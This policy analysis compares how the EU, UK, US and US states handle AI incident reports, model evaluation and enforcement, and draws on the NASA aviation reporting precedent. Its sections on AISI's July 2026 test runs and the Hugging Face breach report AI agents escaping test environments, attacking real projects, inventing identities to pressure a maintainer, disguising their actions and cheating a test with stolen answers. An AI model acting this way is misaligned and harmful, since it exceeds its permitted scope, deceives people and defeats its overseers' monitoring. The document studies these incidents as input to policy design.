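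A provider can sometimes avoid an order by committing to mitigation measures during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider of the cold-store model might promise, for instance, that its agents will ask a human before they act on conflicting readings. If it later broke a binding commitment, the Commission could reopen fining proceedings that it had closed.

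Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies already have under the EU's market surveillance rules for products. An unofficial commentary, RGPD's *Article 94*, summarises these as the rights to know about a procedure, present arguments during it and challenge the decision.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens fining proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. A provider might argue that this power goes further than the Act allows, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures and an implementing regulation can only fill in the details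 of existing powers. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

### Whether silence is punishable

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four things for which the Commission can fine a provider, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

- infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
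- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The list does not mention incident reports, but its first item is broad enough to cover a failure to report, because a provider that breaks its reporting duty under Article 55(1)(c) infringes a provision of the Act. A provider can therefore be punished for failing to report even if the Commission never sent a request and the incident was nobody's fault.

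The Commission would still have to prove that the event met the definition of a serious incident, that the delay was undue, and that the provider was at least negligent. A company could say that it never knew its model was involved, but Article 55 also requires it to keep track of relevant information. If it ignored complaints or never looked for incidents, its ignorance may itself count as negligence.

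### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
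| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The ceiling is therefore much higher relative to turnover for a small provider. Article 101 has no exception for smaller companies. Legal 500 mentions a rule under which small and mid-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, but that rule is in Article 99, which covers other fines under the Act. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

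A fast-growing company benefits because the ceiling on fines is based on the preceding year's turnover. If its turnover rises from €4 billion to €12 billion, the ceiling for the second year is €120 million, or 1% of that year's turnover.

The Commission can set a fine below the maximum. It considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and takes into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice. A signatory that reported two days late could therefore receive a smaller fine than a company that concealed a death for a year.

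For a large provider, losing access to the market may be worse than any fine. Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns a quarter of it from one model in the EU. Withdrawing the model would cost it about €13.7 million a day in sales, which would exceed the maximum fine after 44 days. Edwin Weijdema of the software vendor Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, as he said they had under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. This is a vendor employee's forecast, but the calculation above also suggests that large companies have more reason to fear an order than a fine.

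### The provider's defence and the time limits

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can also ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the rest unredacted, on condition that they do not show it to the provider. Neither they nor the provider can see internal papers of the Commission, the Board or the Scientific Panel, so a provider facing a case after a qualified alert may never learn how the panel's members debated the alert.

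A provider can then go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Appealing therefore carries some risk.

None of these safeguards is use protection, so the Commission can rely on a provider's own incident report as evidence against it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Failing to report an incident is arguably a continuing breach. If the provider in the Belgian case did not report the incident until March 2028, the Commission would have until March 2033. Any step in its investigation restarts the five years, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue. A request sent in June 2030 would move the deadline to June 2035. Further steps could extend it again, but only to March 2038, since the total may not exceed ten years. Time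 spent in court does not count.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The powers described so far concern models. The original Act also gave the office "powers to monitor and supervise" systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). But that provision did not explicitly exclude national authorities from supervising those systems.

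The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made the office "exclusively competent" for these systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. The regulation also extended the rule to cases where one company in a group develops the model and another develops the system, so a company cannot avoid the office's supervision by moving its chatbot business into a subsidiary. The office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

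The amended *Article 75* makes exceptions for systems related to products covered by their own EU safety legislation, for systems in critical infrastructure that the Act lists as high-risk, and for some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. In the Belgian case, the agent comes from a separate software company, so a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise only the model. If the model's provider had also sold the agent, the office would supervise both, unless an exception applied.

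The office also has stronger investigative powers over these systems than Articles 91 to 93 provide for models. According to Mondaq, it can inspect a provider's premises and interview people there. Legal 500 adds that it can impose periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but the power it grants over model providers is to impose fines.

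If a company's own chatbot has harmed someone, officials can visit its offices and question the engineers who worked on the chatbot. If the same model did the harm in another company's product, the AI Office can demand documents and test the model, but Articles 91 to 93 do not allow it to inspect the model provider's premises.

### The case for keeping the tasks together

Supporters of the EU's arrangement can point out that a report gives evaluators something specific to test. In the Belgian case, it would lead them to test conflicting sensor readings, a situation they might not have thought of among the thousands in which an agent can fail. If a separate agency received the report, it could pass it on to the evaluators, but it would first need permission to share business secrets, and it might leave out technical detail they needed.

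A test can also show whether the report was right. The provider writes the root cause analysis and decides when the incident is resolved, and it has an interest in finding a minor cause and a cheap fix. An evaluator who reproduces the failure after the supposed fix has strong evidence that the analysis was wrong. Unlike an institute without legal powers, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

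The power to fine gives companies a financial reason to report incidents. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company €30 million in repairs and lost customers, and that the fine for hiding it would be €600 million. A company that cared only about money would report if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 5%, because 5% of €600 million is €30 million. If it expected a fine of only €100 million, it would report only if that chance was above 30%. Evaluations, complaints and whistleblowers all increase the chance of discovery, so they make the fine more effective. But if a report can itself lead to a fine, the expected cost of reporting rises and the company has less reason to report.

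This last part of the argument does not strictly require a single body, since a separate agency could receive the reports and tell the enforcer which companies had failed to send one. The link between reports and tests is a better reason for combining the tasks in one body, because the people who read a report can then ask for exactly the access they need to check it.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier similarly defended the rules as "fully fit for purpose". The New Indian Express reports that the Commission considers them to be working because they have already forced providers to give information to regulators. Regnier declined to give details, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies disclosed anything they would otherwise have kept secret. The Commission also expects the same office to hold the informal talks and to use formal powers if the talks fail, so a provider's engineers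 know that the people questioning them informally can later make a binding request.

In November 2026 three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders in an open letter to ensure that the Commission makes full use of these powers. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the letter (Uuk, 2026). According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the organisations called for the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines".

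The letter's other main argument, according to Uuk, is that the EU should build the capacity to verify providers' claims about, for example, computing use and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The same reasoning applies to incident reports. The provider decides whether its model was involved and what went wrong, and an office that can only read the reports has to take the provider's word for both.

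The organisations take the AI Office's combination of tasks as given, and Uuk's summary does not compare it with a system in which a separate body receives the reports. Their letter therefore supports using the existing powers more strongly than it supports choosing this arrangement over another. They also call for more capacity to verify claims, which implies that the EU does not yet have enough. Without that capacity, a report may prompt a test that nobody at the office can carry out.

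## Institutes without legal powers in the UK and the US

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have to ask for access to a model, while the Commission can demand it.

### What the two institutes do and on what authority

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament. It can hire researchers, buy computing power and sign agreements like any other team of civil servants, but it cannot order a company to do anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's role as evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced ("frontier") models and finding risks before they reach the public.

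The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. These set out plans for cooperation but are not legally binding. Even so, AISI, which calls itself a "trusted testing partner", can switch off the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, to see what a model can do without them.

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name matches an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

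The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps companies develop voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign models and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Guarding against foreign regulation could make it an awkward partner for the AI Office, which regulates several American companies.

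Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the centre in 2024. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Commerce Department figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

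Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. Lutnick designated it for its role. A draft bill of June 2026 would establish the centre in law, and later that month the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte with the same aim, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

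Without such a law, the executive can reorganise the centre as it likes. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The move might get test results to decision-makers faster, but it would also bring the people who run the tests closer to politics.

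### Neither institute has the task of receiving incident reports

NIST's list of the US centre's tasks covers agreements, evaluations, standards and foreign competition, but not incident reports. AISI also describes its role in terms of evaluating models, and mentions no duty on companies to report incidents to it. A company can still phone either institute about an incident, and engineers who already work with its evaluators may well do so, but no rule specifies which events they must report or by when.

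A company can also tell the institutes nothing. Suppose the cold-store agent from the Belgian case had spoiled the medicines in Leeds instead. AISI could ask the model's provider for the logs, but the provider could refuse. AISI could then test whatever version of the model it had access to, warn ministers or publish what it knew.

The US government wants incident reports, but it is building the system for them elsewhere. On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had set up five days earlier, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told them that its models had used government systems without authorisation. Their statement called disclosure "not optional" but cited no statute and named no penalty. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo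 and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, got the job of building the reporting system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The system is meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The Super Intelligence Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

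One of this group's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for unfair or deceptive practices. If the plan goes ahead, the American evaluators will still be unable to punish anyone, but the officials who read companies' incident reports will include the head of an enforcement agency.

### The case for evaluators who cannot punish

A company that shows a regulator an unreleased model may be giving it evidence to use against the company. If the evaluators work for an institute that cannot fine anyone, an engineer can tell them which safeguard the company trusts least and ask them to try to break it before release.

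NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that the US centre, working with AISI, found security issues in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made as a result, although nobody had ordered them to fix the issues or disclose them. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can lead to changes, but everyone who described the work had an interest in presenting it as a success.

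Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They found that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often require opposite designs. For instance, companies may not report voluntarily to an agency that can fine them. The study is about incident reports, but a company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model has the same worry about being punished.

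An institute can also specialise in testing. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent has to complete a task such as finding protected data. Its researchers can focus on improving these tests, whereas the AI Office also has to prepare cases that will stand up in court. An institute's evaluators can tell a company about a suspected weakness right away, after only a few strange results, while an official who may later have to prove an infringement has reason to wait for more evidence.

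Institutes can also work across borders more easily. The AI Office has authority over American companies because they place models on the EU market. AISI needs only a company's agreement, and it regularly tests American models, including versions that no customer can buy. In July 2026 it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 dozens of times with the classifiers off. The EU's months-long wait to test Mythos followed US export control orders, not a refusal by Anthropic, so it is weak evidence on whether companies prefer evaluators without powers.

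### What consent cannot guarantee

A company can refuse testing, limit it to certain models or stop it after an unwelcome result, for example a week before a launch it has promised investors. If a company shares four models and withholds a fifth, the institute's evaluators will have no reason to ask about the fifth unless someone tells them it exists.

Even when evaluators get access to a model, nobody has to act on what they find. If AISI discovered that a model could help an amateur attack a water company, it could tell the provider and the British government, but it could not delay the release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, has therefore argued that AISI needs statutory powers, including powers to access models and block the release of unsafe ones.

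It is also unclear how much of the present cooperation comes from trust. The US centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies must already have been negotiating by then, so the reports did not cause the agreements. But a company that expects regulation has a good reason to cooperate with a weak institute first, and may become less willing if it stops expecting regulation. The record of voluntary access since 2024 therefore doesn't show how companies would treat an institute if they were sure that nothing stronger would replace it.

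The institutes could gain statutory powers without losing the advantage they now have. Parliament could, for instance, let AISI require access and have a court fine companies that refused, while barring anyone from using the test results to punish a company. Engineers might still be more guarded than they are now, because evaluators who compel access are rarely as welcome as those who are invited. A power to block releases would be harder to reconcile with candour, since a bad test result could then cost a company far more than a fine.

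### AISI's 122 test runs of July 2026

Evaluators can also cause incidents. On the morning of 28 July 2026, a security alert showed that data was leaving one of AISI's test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI declared a security incident and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert.

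The institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
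|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages intended to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

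The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this the clearest example it had seen of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

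Agents misbehaved in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior.

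AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran. It is now adding such monitoring and will require staff to justify internet access each time. The incident also bears on the argument for voluntary testing, because companies had trusted AISI to run their models without the usual filters, and an agent targeted strangers on the internet under those conditions.

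### Who hears about an evaluator's incident

AISI told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted, and approached other affected parties. It then published a detailed account. AISI's list of those it informed does not include a regulator. It is investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI and plans an independent review by METR, the Californian research organisation. AISI and METR are still discussing the review's scope.

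AISI disclosed more than any of the rules in this area would have required. But it chose whom to tell and how much to publish, as a company does when it reports voluntarily. A less candid evaluator could have deleted the malicious code, apologised to the maintainer and said nothing more.

The AI Act would probably not have required anyone to report the episode. The duty in Article 55 applies to providers, so AISI would not have had to report to the AI Office. Anthropic and OpenAI are providers, but by AISI's account the agents caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49). Under the Code, the episode looks like a near miss, which signatories do not have to report on its own.

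The AI Office could be in a similar position when it tests a model. Suppose one of its agents got onto the internet and damaged a company's servers. The model's provider might then have to report the office's mistake to the office. The provider might not know what had happened, because the Commission can require it to switch off its logs of what the evaluators do. The AI Act makes no other body responsible for receiving a report about such a test, so the office would have to investigate itself or ask someone else to investigate.

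### Why OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach

In the same month, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from one of its internal tests and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July 2026. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two researchers at LawAI, an institute for law and AI policy, concluded that "arguably" none of the American state laws on AI incidents had obliged OpenAI to do so.

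California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories apply only after someone has been injured or killed, or after the damage has reached the level of a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach involved no injuries and limited financial damage, so these three categories did not apply.

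The remaining category requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in turn:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which may count. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
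- **No test designed to produce the behaviour.** This condition is arguably met. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, but as far as anyone knows it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The authors consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was a long way from the mass injury or damage that the laws are concerned with.

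All of these conditions must be met. The third arguably was, since a model that finds an unknown software flaw and uses it to break into a company might do the same to a hospital. But a company that does not want to report can dispute each condition and needs to defeat only one. It is also the only party with the logs that would settle the question. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this information, so a law should not require anyone to establish it first.

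The EU's definition covers infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a company may have to tell the AI Office, but not California, about an attack that exposes customers' personal data. The definition has no category for deception, so if a model deceived its developer and showed that it could cause a catastrophe but harmed nobody, the company would have to tell only California.

Even when the state laws apply, they require little more than the incident's date and a short summary. Such a report would leave out most of what experts wanted to know about the Hugging Face incident, such as how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. Arnold and Llerena think voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute, because companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

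They would require companies to report the most serious events, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed, including events involving models that companies use only internally. In urgent cases, they suggest that the company send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the problem. They also want the agencies that receive the reports to have investigative powers, which would bring them somewhat closer to the EU's arrangement.

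### The state offices that receive reports

In California, companies have had to report serious incidents since 1 January 2026 to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Under SB 53, a company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. If a company does not report, the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

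New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Here too, the attorney general can sue a company that fails to report.

Neither law gives its office the power to test a model. If a company reported to California's office that one of its models had deceived it, officials could read the summary and pass it on, but they would need someone else to check the company's explanation. The obvious candidate is the US centre, which has no mandate to receive the report and would need the company's consent to run the tests.

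Arnold and Llerena warn that society bears most of the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit if the information stays in a state agency with limited authority. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of models, because the federal government will usually lead on threats to national security. They add that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements, so American officials could learn about an American company's incident from the EU.

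The June 2026 draft bill in Congress would establish the US centre in law, require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, and stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop.

For now, the four tasks are divided as follows:

| Body | Receives incident reports | Evaluates models | Investigates causes | Enforces the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
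| AI Office (EU) | Yes, by law | Yes, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access | In part: the provider gives the first account and the office can test it | Yes: it prepares cases and the Commission decides |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | No mandate; companies may tell it voluntarily | Yes, with the company's consent | Its own incidents, and others if companies cooperate | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US), under its new name | No mandate; companies may tell it voluntarily | Yes, with the company's consent | No mandate, though its tests may help | No |
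| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Yes, by law, since January 2026 | No | No specific power | No: the attorney general goes to court |
| New office in the Department of Financial Services (New York) | Yes, by law, from January 2027 | No | No specific power | Mainly the attorney general, who goes to court |

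## The case for keeping incident reports away from the enforcer

Suppose the provider in the Belgian case writes in its initial report that the software company complained on 9 October. Including the date is honest and useful, but the date is also the best evidence that the report arrived three days late, so a cautious lawyer would suggest leaving it out.

The argument for keeping reports away from the enforcer generalises from cases like this:

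1. The enforcer can use a report to fine the company that wrote it.
2. A company that knows this will report late, interpret its duty narrowly or not report at all.
3. The regulator then learns less, especially about near misses, which a company can most easily keep quiet.
4. Near misses are the most common warnings of a disaster, so the regulator loses the information that would best help it prevent one.
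5. The law should therefore send reports to another body or stop the enforcer from using them against their authors.

The first step is a legal claim, and it holds for the AI Act. The second is an empirical claim about how companies behave, and people mostly disagree about the size of the effect. A company that stays silent also risks a fine. The company in the earlier example, which faced a €600 million fine for hiding an incident, would report if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 5%. If the report also exposed it to an expected fine of €60 million for the fault itself, that threshold would rise to 15%. Fear of being fined over a report makes silence more attractive, but a regulator can offset this by catching enough of the companies that hide incidents.

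Penalties for failing to report don't help with near misses, because no company has to report a near miss on its own. A company that sees a risk in reporting one can stay silent without penalty, and the regulator could miss many reports as a result. Nobody knows how common near misses are relative to harmful events for AI models, but Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

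Keeping incident reports away from the enforcer could mean sending them to another recipient, hiding the reporter's identity, or limiting what the enforcer may do with them. A legislature can make any of these changes without the other two, though people often lump them together. Wei and Heim's framework helps to separate them by describing a reporting system as seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens after a report.

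### How American pilots came to report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can punish pilots, first tried to overcome their fear of reporting while still receiving the reports itself. According to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), many near collisions went unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared punishment. From 1 January 1968, the FAA promised not to act against anyone involved in a near collision that it learned of through a report. It planned to do this for a year but extended the policy, which ended on 31 December 1971, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972).

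Accounts of what happened next conflict. Eisenbraun writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year and that reports then fell so sharply that the programme became useless. He relies on testimony to Congress, but the FAA's circulars show that the immunity lasted four years. According to the agency's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA no longer needed the policy because later data had confirmed its first study. A sharp fall in reports after 1971 would be strong evidence for the second step of the argument, but Eisenbraun gives no figures.

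On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a history of the reporting system that the crash helped bring about.

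In the spring of 1975 the FAA opened its own, broader programme. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else could report hazards directly to the agency. If someone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would not discipline anyone involved, unless the case concerned an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It would also withhold names from the public on written request, as far as the law allowed.

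Even so, most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun reports that they distrusted the FAA partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in its earlier study of near collisions. Reynard also writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that misgivings about the enforcement agency persisted despite its promise. He later ran the system that replaced the programme, so he had an interest in the comparison.

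The FAA responded by asking NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA is best known for space flight but also does research on aviation, and it had no power to punish pilots. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on 15 April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) describes how it worked:

- The reporter's name was on a tear-off strip. NASA stamped the strip and returned it as a receipt, and normally removed other identifying details within 24 to 48 hours.
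- NASA told the FAA promptly about urgent hazards, but without names.
- NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The FAA also received both kinds, and NASA did not remove the names.
- The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether someone had reported a particular incident. If someone had done so in time, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved.
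- In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could punish someone on the basis of other evidence.

NASA received 1,464 reports in its first three months of running the reporting system, according to Billings, one of the system's founders. It sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and got 108 responses, 70 of which led to action. Eisenbraun writes that the volume rose about tenfold when NASA took over, but this figure too comes from testimony, much of it by aviation groups that wanted to keep the waiver. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year when the system's designers had expected 2,000, a comparison that is better documented.

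The FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, so the waiver alone cannot explain why reporters trusted the new system more. The change of recipient is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The FAA had also consulted the aviation organisations, and at their request the database left out airline names and aircraft makes and models. Some pilots may also have trusted the system because of the tear-off strip, regardless of what they thought of NASA.

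### The price of the waiver

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver. He told Congress that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that the waiver had prevented another 116. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

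Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that in about 28% of the lost cases the agency had failed to ask NASA about the incident within 45 days. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. If Burton was right, the waiver itself caused the loss of about a third of the cases, or some 37 over two years. Those losses still matter, since each case may have involved a pilot who had endangered passengers.

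The two sides' compromise took effect in July 1979. The waiver now covered only the person who filed the report, and only if the violation was inadvertent and the person had no earlier violation on record. The FAA could also formally find that the person had broken a rule, although it would not impose a penalty. At the same time, it adopted a regulation barring it from using reports to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement actions, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

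The compromise separated two protections, which Reynard calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Use immunity, or use protection, keeps the report out of the case against its author, but the enforcer can still punish the author using other evidence. Transactional immunity spares the author the penalty whatever the evidence. Reynard thinks a reporting system could succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

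The later record is consistent with his view. NASA had received about 17,000 reports by 1979 and, according to its history of the system, more than 558,000 by about April 2002, so the narrower waiver did not stop people from reporting. But reporters have kept some of both protections, and FAA rules still offer limited immunity to those who file within ten days. The record therefore cannot show how many people would report with use protection alone.

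### A regulator can also mishandle reports

Fear of punishment is one reason to send incident reports to a body other than the regulator. Another is that a regulator may not want to hear bad news about the industry it oversees, because the news reflects on the regulator too. Wei and Heim mention this incentive, and the FAA's treatment of near collisions in the 1980s is a good example.

After a strike in 1981, the US government dismissed three-quarters of its air traffic controllers. In *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, Moore (1987) describes how the FAA then repeatedly cited a falling number of near collisions as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group obtained the original field reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the agency's database. The FAA later raised its count for 1984 from 299 to 589 and admitted that near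 collisions had been increasing since the strike.

The FAA entered a report in the database only after its inspectors had investigated, and some inspectors never did. This could happen without anyone being dishonest, but a body with no stake in the result might have noticed the missing reports sooner. The AI Office has a similar conflict of interest, because it is supposed to promote the EU's competitiveness as well as supervise models.

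### How far the precedent applies to AI

A separate recipient does not guarantee that anyone will report. The American railway regulator copied ASRS and also asked NASA to run its system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Participation was voluntary, whereas the AI Act obliges providers to report.

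ASRS also covers different events from the AI Office's system. It collects voluntary reports from individuals about events that fell short of an accident, and does not protect reports of accidents. If someone died because of an aircraft, ASRS would pass the report to investigators with the reporter's name attached. The AI Act requires companies to report events that have already caused harm. ASRS is therefore a good argument for a confidential channel for near misses, but a much weaker one for shielding the reports that Article 55 requires.

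Anonymity would also be much harder to achieve. NASA can remove a pilot's name and leave a story that could have happened to thousands of others. Few companies make models with systemic risk, and an incident report has to identify the model. Even without the model's name, a description of its tools and behaviour would often identify the company. Sending the report to a separate body would help only if the law also stopped that body from passing it to the AI Office, or stopped the AI Office from using it.

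Wei and Heim add that competition among AI developers may discourage sharing, and that harms from general-purpose models occur in many industries. One agency may understand everything that can go wrong on a runway, but none has similar expertise in hospitals, power grids and software companies at once.

### EU aviation law separates the investigator and limits the use of reports

The EU has used both solutions in aviation. Regulation 996/2010 requires each member state to have an authority that investigates accidents and serious incidents and is functionally independent of the aviation regulator. Its investigators look for causes and may not assign blame or liability, and any criminal inquiry is separate.

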